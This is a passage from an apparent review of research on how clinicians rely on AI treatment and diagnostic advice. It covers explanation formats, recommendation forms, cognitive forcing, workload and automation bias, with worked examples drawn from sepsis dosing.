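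Doctors who rated the explanation's usefulness highly did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who did not. Doctors in training rated its usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and consultants rated it at 1.97. A hospital that asks its staff whether they find explanations helpful will therefore learn little about whether the explanations change prescriptions.

The 2023 paper also cites the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations did harm even when they came with explanations.

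### When the explanation shows the fault

An explanation can fail because it contains no sign of the error, as in the London simulation, or because the reader does not recognise the sign. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the second possibility by asking clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' respiratory failure with AI models, some accurate and others deliberately biased. According to OR Manager (2023), a trade publication for operating-room managers, the study included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and half of them received explanations with the AI's predictions.

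The explanations marked the parts of an image that the model had used. In some of the biased cases, they made the bias very clear. For example, University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes images that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw an accurate model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% with a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce that loss. To catch such an error, a clinician has to know that bone is the wrong area to examine, notice that the model relied on it, and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. A doctor reading a sepsis policy's explanation would have to make a similar inference from a list of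 laboratory values, which is probably harder.

### The skin-disease experiments

The largest comparison of explanation types, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*).

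Lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI classified ten of the photographs correctly. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four formats: the prediction with only a confidence score, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the predicted label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images.

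Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. With only two possible answers, every change in accuracy also changed how often people agreed with the AI, so the results fit the test exactly.

| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
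| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation failed the test because it raised agreement with wrong advice (by 6.5 points) more than agreement with right advice (by 4.8 points). The heat map and the similar images changed agreement with right and wrong advice by almost equal amounts. After adjustment for differences between participants, the extra loss from written explanations was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

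Written explanations nevertheless produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. If participants responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, explanations would give better overall accuracy than the bare prediction until the AI was wrong in about 42% of cases. If it were wrong in only 2%, explanations would add about 47 correct answers per 1,000 cases and lose about one. They would then do more harm than good only if following wrong advice were more than about 36 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true of a tenfold overdose, but overall accuracy would not show the difference in harm.

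The language model's explanations seldom contained invented details. In one case, the AI misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model supported the error with plausible observations, matching the mole's uneven shape to the usual warning signs of cancer. Lay people found written explanations more convincing than heat maps or similar images, even when dermatologists had judged the text to be low quality.

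The physicians had a harder task. They typed in as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered more than 30 skin conditions, and the AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Its help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

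Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted them. The low starting accuracy makes this conclusion less convincing. The 153 physicians saw about 380 cases with wrong predictions. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of these correctly without the AI, the wrong predictions could have changed only about 44 correct answers to incorrect ones. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have lowered the score.

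The researchers also counted as "deferential" anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI but was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of meeting that definition. The definition therefore helps explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice. The team interprets that lower accuracy as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

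The comparison with 320 medical students is more useful. They did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu proposes that this is because experts judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. The junior doctor on a night shift is probably somewhere between the two groups.

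One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without the AI. A physician who feels unsure when wrong is more likely to ask a colleague.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Half the participants in each experiment gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then decided again. The others saw the advice first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Xu and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong.

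There is suggestive evidence that people defer more when the advice comes first. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average with advice first, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. That amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each. Final accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

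Earlier research on diagnostic support, cited in the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, found that suggestions helped most before physicians had formed a hypothesis. So asking physicians for their own judgement before they see the advice may prevent some over-reliance but cause some under-reliance.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

One explanation format has raised specialists' diagnostic accuracy in a randomised experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience, on 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

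| Format | Gain over no AI (points) | Followed right diagnosis with correct explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis with incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right.

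That account fits the comparison with the list, whose readers followed most of the wrong diagnoses. Five named possibilities may look like a complete set and discourage a radiologist from thinking of a sixth. The account fits the comparison with the short answer less well. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed right advice almost as often as those given the short answer, and the rates for wrong advice were also almost the same, so in these cases the reasoning did not help them tell right advice from wrong. The clearest difference came when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was incorrect. Radiologists then followed the step-by-step advice 94.0% of the time and the short answer 81.2% of the time. Their decisions were right, but the mistakes in the reasoning should have put off anyone checking it carefully.

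The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, solving 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the short answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Radiologists would follow a correct answer about nine times in ten, so one extra correct case in 20 could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, that advantage was no longer significant, and radiologists with the list scored slightly higher (95.8% against 94.0%). Restricting the cases in this way removed many in which help could make a difference, so the result does not show that step-by-step reasoning is useless.

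The result is only slightly encouraging for a sepsis policy. GPT-4 produced its diagnosis and its reasons together, and giving the reasons may have improved the diagnosis. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses a dose from its action values, so a language model that explains the dose afterwards cannot improve it. That language model is more like the one that wrote the explanations for Xu and colleagues.

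### Reliability on similar cases

Software could show physicians how often it has been right about similar patients instead of explaining its recommendation. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for clinical decision support. They cite a study of 272 participants in which this information improved decisions, but stating the system's overall accuracy did not.

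The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited US adults online rather than clinicians and asked them to guess whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model to find groups of people for whom the AI tended to be right or wrong. For each guess, they displayed the AI's accuracy in the relevant group.

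Participants without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions were right 79.0% of the time, and those who also saw its overall accuracy, 79.6%. Participants who were shown its accuracy on similar people were right 81.5% of the time, and those shown a confidence score for each prediction, 82.5%. Only these last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. The group shown accuracy on similar people beat the group shown overall accuracy by 1.9 points, about one standard error, so the study does not establish that either approach is better than the other. Ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as the method that Gurney and colleagues favour.

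The researchers chose the AI's errors so that the reliability figures were appropriately low for half of them and misleadingly high for the rest. This lets us see when such information is dangerous. The table shows participants' odds of agreeing with the AI relative to those of people who saw only its predictions, so a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, with low reliability | AI wrong, with misleadingly high reliability |
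|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing the AI's overall accuracy raised agreement by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance. The case-by-case figures passed the test when they were sound, but misleadingly high figures made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. In the original results, information about similar cases did more harm than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong but confident, although Gurney and colleagues describe it as especially valuable in those cases. It may have done less harm than a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

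How uncertainty is displayed also matters. In a skin-cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that accurate uncertainty estimates helped people adjust their reliance when shown as frequencies, such as "right in 8 of 10 cases", but that accuracy alone was not enough.

Such a figure would be hard for a hospital to produce for a treatment policy, because hospital records do not contain a correct dose for each patient. Researchers in the income study, by contrast, could count the AI's correct predictions. Developers could instead report how many similar patients had received the recommended dose, and how the policy's estimated results compared with clinicians' results in that group. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues studied appeared worse than clinicians for patients with problems in several organ systems, and a physician treating such a patient would want to know this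 before following its advice. But that estimate was uncertain, and showing it as a single precise figure could mislead physicians in the same way as the high reliability figures in the income study.

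## How should a treatment recommendation be presented?

Designers have to choose what form the advice takes, as well as whether to explain it. The software can recommend one dose, offer several, predict the outcome of each, comment on the physician's own plan, or give no advice when it has too little data. Each form leaves the physician with a different problem to solve. The table shows how each form might look for the patient in the earlier example, whose blood pressure is still low at three in the morning after two litres of fluid.

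| Form | What the screen might show | What the physician must still work out | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose | Noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Whether the dose suits this patient and what the alternatives are | Accepting a wrong dose, or rejecting a sound plan because one detail looks odd |
| Range or set | Noradrenaline at 0.05 to 0.15, or another half litre of fluid | Which option to choose | Treating every listed option as safe and forgetting the unlisted ones |
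| Predicted outcome of each option | Survival of 80% with noradrenaline and 75% with fluid | Whether the patients behind the figures are comparable | Choosing by a difference that comes from chance or from how ill the patients were |
| Comment on the physician's plan | A warning that similar patients did worse with more fluid | A complete plan, and then whether the warning applies | Taking the absence of a warning as approval |
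| No advice | A notice that there are too few similar patients | Everything | Taking the lack of data as a reason to avoid an unusual treatment |

### One recommended dose

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), by Sivaraman's group, examined how clinicians respond to a single recommendation. The group retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients and built an interface that charts a patient's vital signs and laboratory results in four-hour steps. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians used it to choose treatments for four real patients from hospital records, thinking aloud as they worked. They had no AI advice for the first patient. For the second, the interface recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor in a line of text. For the third, it also charted the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation. For the fourth, it instead ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed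 how often clinicians had chosen each.

Clinicians made the same choice as the software in about 42% of decisions when its advice was on screen, compared with 33% when it was not. Each condition had only 24 decisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The team also picked patients for whom the software disagreed with the most common past treatment, so the 42% rate can't be used to estimate how often clinicians would ordinarily accept its advice.

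The clinicians' spoken comments were more informative. Seven ignored the advice in every case. Twelve "negotiated", adopting part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own judgement. The last two, both attending physicians (the most senior doctors in the unit), trusted the software enough to accept at least part of its advice every time.

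One negotiator, for example, did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours for a response. The researchers regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw a range of reasonable treatments and could override details for specific reasons. But the policy's value estimates are for pairs of doses, so a doctor who combines its vasopressor dose with a different amount of fluid has chosen another of the 25 actions, one the policy did not recommend. That action has its own estimated value, perhaps based on very few past patients. A screen could update the estimate when the doctor edits the order.

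Clinicians also objected to the doses and the four-hour treatment period. The middle fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, probably because patients in the records received little fluid in most four-hour periods. One clinician said giving so little was "like sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally check the response to fluid within an hour or two.

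The researchers suggest that software could recommend a general strategy, such as fluid without a vasopressor, and give an exact dose only when the dose is known to affect survival. This would prevent doctors from rejecting a sound strategy because of an unusual dose, but it would also leave them more to decide. One clinician who agreed with the overall plan liked being given an exact amount of fluid because it gave them one less decision to make, and an overloaded doctor might well feel the same.

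### Several acceptable doses

A range or list of options, like those Tang's set-valued policies produce, lets the physician use knowledge the software lacks. The physician still has to choose, and needs to know whether the options appear together because they would work about equally well or because the records contain too little data to tell them apart.

Even an unranked list influences physicians. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 critical care fellows to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis patients. Fellows have finished their general hospital training and are beginning to make decisions independently. Each fellow in the study saw a different kind of AI information for each of three patients and none for the fourth. One patient needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every kind of AI information mentioned diuretics,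 which remove fluid, in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw AI information for this patient, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without it considered them.

With such small groups, the difference could still be due to chance (p is about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). If the difference is real, a list can remind a tired doctor of a forgotten treatment, but it can also suggest a bad one, and it won't remind the doctor of treatments it leaves out. A long list can also include options that no reasonable doctor would choose, and one fellow asked why the screen should show them.

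Lists may also make cases feel harder. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated their case about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the five ranked treatments than when they had no AI. But they always did the case without AI first and the case with ranked treatments last, so tiredness could explain part of the increase.

### Predicted outcomes for each option

Software can also let physicians select a plan and then show them what happened to similar patients who received it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues built a screen that does this using the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. It shows how many of those who received the selected plan died, or later needed a vasopressor, and highlights any statistically significant difference from the other plans.

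Physicians have to judge whether the patients on each plan are comparable, and a percentage on a screen doesn't help them do that. For two of the study's four patients, the plan with the best predicted outcome was to give neither fluid nor a vasopressor. Many fellows rejected this plan, and one of the two patients had low blood pressure and was producing no urine. The predicted outcome was probably best because patients who receive neither treatment are usually less ill, which is also why the zero-drug policy scored so well in the evaluation of the AI Clinician.

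A screen that shows no difference can mislead too. Suppose that 50 of the 100 similar patients received one plan and 50 received another, and that 15 died on the first plan and 10 on the second. The death rates are 30% and 20%, and the difference has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.09

The difference is only a little larger than its standard error, so the screen would not highlight it, even though it amounts to ten extra deaths per 100 patients. Some fellows felt reassured when the screen showed no significant difference. "It sounds like you could have done anything here," one said. But with so few patients, the records cannot show which plan is better. Showing the range of plausible differences would make this clearer than reporting only whether a difference is significant.

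### Comments on the physician's own plan

Software that critiques a plan waits for the physician to enter an order and then compares it with the policy's preferred action. It displays a warning only if

Q(s, r) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here a is the physician's order, r is the action the policy recommends, and δ is how much worse than r the order must look before the software interrupts. In the earlier example, doses A, B and C had action values of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.42, and the difference between any two had a standard error of about 0.07. If δ is twice that, or 0.14, the software warns a doctor who orders C but not one who orders B.

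Warnings about a physician's orders suit a senior doctor who already has a plan and little time to read. They are less useful to a junior doctor who doesn't know where to start. The main danger is that physicians will treat an order without a warning as checked and approved by the software. If the software's policy shares physicians' habits, it will not warn them about the mistakes they make most often. Each warning also needs to give its reason, because "similar patients did worse on this plan" is grounds to reconsider, while "few doctors do this" may only describe a habit.

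### No advice when the software is unsure

In the interactive screens from *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the software withheld its recommendation if fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the selected plan. This precaution is sensible because even with ten patients, two deaths would give a 95% confidence interval for the death rate of about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to guide a decision.

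The fellows were frustrated that estimates were often missing for the treatments they thought promising. Some also took the lack of data as evidence against the treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues observed four cases in which fellows turned against their own plan after seeing that few earlier clinicians had chosen it. One had wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, and remarked that "pretty much nobody did that". The screen could not show whether this plan was better or worse than the usual one. When the software has no estimate for a plan, the notice should therefore state that the missing estimate is neither a recommendation for the plan nor a warning against it.

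Software that abstains when unsure will also tend to abstain in the cases where physicians want help. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considering a sepsis scenario were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as the first fluids, and more open to it for complex decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to represent the profession, but the fellows in the think-aloud study had similar preferences.

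Recommending a test may be a more useful response to uncertainty. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to diagnosing sepsis. They first interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital used a commercial sepsis risk score. All six had come to ignore it. One physician estimated that in the emergency department the score was three to four hours behind the staff's own judgement, and most said it gave no guidance on what to do next.

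The team then built SepsisLab, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours and draws a shaded band around the estimate to show its uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. Before ordering a test, the clinician can select it and preview how its result might change the estimate. When the real result arrives, the software updates the chart. Six clinicians who tried a prototype liked it and wanted to use it, but this does not show that it would improve diagnosis.

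Dosing software could similarly recommend a bedside test instead of a dose when the action values for fluid and vasopressor are too close to separate. In the 2023 treatment study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said their next step would be to gather more information at the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs, which returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. One said they would settle a disagreement with the AI about the amount of fluid in exactly this way.

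Designers should rank tests by how likely the result is to change the treatment, rather than by how much it reduces the software's uncertainty. Suppose the software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at between 60% and 80%, and doctors on the unit treat anyone above 30%. A blood test that narrows the estimate to between 68% and 72% takes time and does not change the treatment.

### Whether less prescriptive advice is safer

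In the pre-registered experiment on complex sepsis cases, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians one of three types of advice to test how much freedom advice should leave. Looser advice might seem safer than a single recommendation because it forces physicians to use their own judgement instead of accepting the advice without thinking. The model's single recommendation was the best treatment in only 31.8% of these decisions, while physicians without advice chose the best treatment in 47.1%.

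Physicians who saw the simple recommendation nevertheless chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Those who saw a less prescriptive form chose it in 42.9%, significantly less often and slightly below the rate without advice. Showing physicians the two or three plans with the lowest predicted mortality made almost no difference.

Ordinary reliance cannot explain the 56.3%. If physicians had followed the recommendation in some fixed share of cases, whatever its quality, and otherwise decided as they would have without it, their score would have fallen between 31.8% and 47.1%. To do better, they had to recognise good recommendations, or think of something better because of the bad ones. Suppose physicians and software make their mistakes independently, and physicians always recognise the right answer when either has it. The score would then be

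1 − (1 − 0.471) × (1 − 0.318) ≈ 0.64

The actual result is more than halfway from the unaided score to this ideal. According to the researchers, physicians adapted and improved the weak advice, probably because it made them reconsider their first assessment.

In the think-aloud study, for example, one fellow disagreed with a suggestion to withhold vasopressors from the patient who was producing no urine. While arguing against it, the fellow thought of a possible diagnosis, kidney failure caused by liver disease, that gave a specific reason to use vasopressors. A definite recommendation may be easier to argue with than a table of percentages. But responding to a recommendation in this way can lead physicians to rationalise a mistake. Several fellows who were at first surprised by a recommendation thought of new reasons for it and then agreed.

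Prescriptive advice did harm in *Just Following AI Orders*, an experiment in which clinicians and lay people decided whether to call medical help or the police for someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but they called the police more often in emergencies involving African Americans when they received recommendations from a biased algorithm. This task may offer less protection against bad advice than sepsis dosing does, because participants could only accept or reject a recommendation, while a physician can change the amount or timing of a dose.

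The sepsis experiment used only six cases, and a different form of recommendation might have done better with another six. Its standard was the judgement of five experts rather than patients' survival. Even so, it is strong evidence against assuming that vaguer advice is safer. It also complicates the case for having the model abstain. Withholding its advice in complex cases would have removed its worst recommendations, but the physicians who saw those recommendations did better than those who saw none. A hospital should therefore test each form with its own physicians, using cases in which the advice is wrong.

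### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* measures interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and make people think. Hospitals already use some, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. With treatment software, the obvious measure is to require physicians to record their own plan before they see the recommendation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 US adults recruited online. From photographs of meals, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one of three forcing designs, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they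 had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. Participants still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others, so the study does not show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

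Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was right for three-quarters of the meals. The overall averages of 56% and 57% imply that, on those meals, participants were right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Both figures are rough because the averages were rounded. If the AI were wrong in only 20 of every 1,000 cases, forcing would then prevent about four errors and cause about 49. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about 13 times as much harm as missing right advice. That may be true of an extreme vasopressor dose but is unlikely for a small difference in fluid.

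Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, although those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, participants handled the AI's mistakes best with the ones they trusted and liked least. A hospital that chooses an interface by staff vote could therefore end up with the one that protects patients least from the AI's mistakes.

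Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how long decisions took, but for a doctor with 12 patients, a forced wait of 30 seconds per patient would add at least six minutes to every round of decisions. Time is also short when prescribing antidepressants, and Jacobs and colleagues called such choices "time-constrained medical decisions" in the title of a 2021 design study. Recording a plan may take less time than a fixed delay if the doctor was going to enter an order anyway.

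The evidence from physicians is less direct. In the London simulation, everyone prescribed before seeing the AI's doses, so it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. In the dermatology experiment, the order did not significantly affect physicians' final accuracy. At least one fellow in the think-aloud study wanted to review a case personally before seeing the AI's description, so some doctors may accept this kind of forcing more readily than a delay.

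Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the strictest measures for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For sepsis dosing, the software could prompt the physician for a plan every time but require a second look only when the plan and the recommendation differ greatly, or when either meets a definition of a hazardous dose. Most orders would then go through without delay.

Recording the plan first also lets the hospital calculate how far the advice moved the doctor in each decision, by applying the influence measure from the London simulation to the first plan, the recommendation and the final order. Without the first plan, the hospital can't tell whether a doctor whose order matches the recommendation copied it or had already chosen that dose.

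## How do workload, time pressure and long shifts change the use of advice?

A doctor with twelve patients can save time by accepting a recommended dose without checking it or by never opening the software that recommends it. The first leads to over-reliance when the dose is wrong, and the second to under-reliance when it is right. Trying to prevent only one of these failures can make the other worse. For example, if a hospital makes the recommendation pop up automatically so that busy doctors stop missing it, more of them may accept it unchecked.

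Earlier research mostly describes people accepting advice without checking it. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), lists workload, task complexity and lack of time among the influences on automation bias. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. But in a recent emergency department study, doctors late in their shifts tended not to open the software at all.

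### When a check is worth the time

A simple model helps explain both failures. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if

e × f × L > t × v

Here e is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, f is the chance that the check finds the error, and L is the harm avoided by finding it. The check takes t minutes, and v is the value of a minute spent on something else. Harm and time need a common unit, so let one minute of a doctor's time on a quiet night be worth 1.

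Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and catching an error is worth 600 minutes on a quiet night. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 quiet-night minutes, so a four-minute check is worthwhile on a quiet night. On a busy night, when another patient is deteriorating and each minute is worth three quiet-night minutes, the same check takes the equivalent of 12 quiet-night minutes and is not worthwhile. A one-minute check that finds as many errors is worthwhile on both nights, because it takes the equivalent of only 3 quiet-night minutes on the busy one.

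By this reasoning, a doctor who skips the four-minute check on the busy night is not being careless, and a reminder to stay vigilant would not give that doctor more time. Designers can make the check quicker by showing the blood pressure trend, the fluid balance and the previous doses next to the recommendation, so the doctor doesn't have to search for them on three other screens.

A quicker check may also find fewer errors, so the better check can depend on how busy the night is. Suppose the one-minute check finds only 50% of errors, for an expected benefit of 6. On the quiet night, its net benefit is 6 − 1 = 5, slightly less than the longer check's 9.6 − 4 = 5.6. On the busy night, its net benefit is still 3, while the longer check's is −2.4.

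The model also implies that more reliable software can harm more patients. Suppose developers reduce the error rate from 20 in 1,000 recommendations to five. The expected benefit of a four-minute check falls to 0.005 × 0.8 × 600 = 2.4, which is too little to justify the check even on a quiet night. Doctors who checked everything from the old system let through four errors in 1,000. If they stop checking the new one, they let through all five. Slightly more patients are then harmed, but doctors save 4,000 minutes per 1,000 recommendations, which outweighs the added harm in the model.

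The model leaves out several factors. Doctors don't know the chance of error for the patient in front of them, and an average of 2% may hide a much higher rate in complex cases. The harm from an error also varies, so a check that isn't worth making for a small change in fluid may be well worth making for a large increase in vasopressor. A hurried check can lead a doctor to reject a good dose, which the formula doesn't include. A tired doctor may be less likely to spot an error even after looking in the right place. Regular checking also maintains the skill doctors need when the software fails. Few doctors would make this calculation at the bedside, and they are more likely to follow habits they formed on ordinary nights.

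Doctors face a similar choice about whether to open the software. Suppose that its advice has a 5% chance of improving a decision and that the improvement is worth 100, for an expected benefit of 5. If opening and reading it takes two minutes, that time is worth 2 on the quiet night and 6 on the busy one, so the busy doctor leaves the software closed. If the dose instead appears automatically in the order form, seeing it takes almost no time, but the four-minute check still takes more time than the busy doctor can spare, so she is tempted to accept the dose unchecked. The same workload can therefore lead doctors to miss useful advice or to accept advice unchecked, depending on where it appears.

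### Errors that survive a check

People accept wrong advice when their workload is heavy, and they may also do so when the advice is hard to check. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. It found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the software's output was hard to verify. Most researchers who study how people work with machines had believed that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant compared with working without automation, so the link with difficult verification is only suggestive. If the link is real, even a doctor with only one sepsis patient might accept a wrong vasopressor dose, because no reference book gives the correct dose for a particular patient.

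*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows how people can check and still miss an error. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed lists of medicines for imaginary patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about prescriptions but did not recommend treatments. Students could open a standard drug reference within the system, and the researchers told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

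Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios without warnings and 8% with correct warnings. When the software warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous one in 78% of scenarios, so they did worse with faulty software than with none.

More work did not increase this over-reliance. With the faulty software, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of scenarios with three medicines to prescribe and 75% of those with eight. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. These results are evidence against workload being the main cause of over-reliance. But one interruption is much milder than a night on a busy ward, and students were already missing so many errors that the rate had limited room to rise.

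*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined how students used the drug reference. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the faulty software had not warned about it than when they had no software. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it without software, 27% with faulty software and 18% with correct software. They also spent 20% of their time on it when they had eight medicines to check, compared with 34% when they had three.

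With the faulty software, 46% of participants missed the error even though they had opened the medicine entry they needed to identify it. Without software, 35% did. Using the 46% figure in the model lowers the chance that a check finds the error from 0.8 to about 0.54. The expected benefit then falls from 9.6 to about 6.5, so a four-minute check is worthwhile only if a minute spent elsewhere is worth less than about 1.6. Designers therefore have to make the decisive fact easy to notice as well as quick to reach. If the AI recommends more fluid, that fact might be that the patient has already accumulated ten litres.

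The group also measured mental effort and found that students who missed errors had experienced less of it than those who caught them. One explanation is that these students took the lack of a warning from the software as reassurance and stopped looking. If doctors respond the same way, a hospital cannot find skipped checks by asking its staff when they felt most overloaded, because skipping a check makes the work feel easier.

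### Experts with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The experts assessed 20 images without help and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The task is diagnostic, but a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong treatment because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. The team counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test.

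In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without help gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, correct AI advice led an expert to correct a mistake. Half of the harmful changes happened with the countdown and half without it. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

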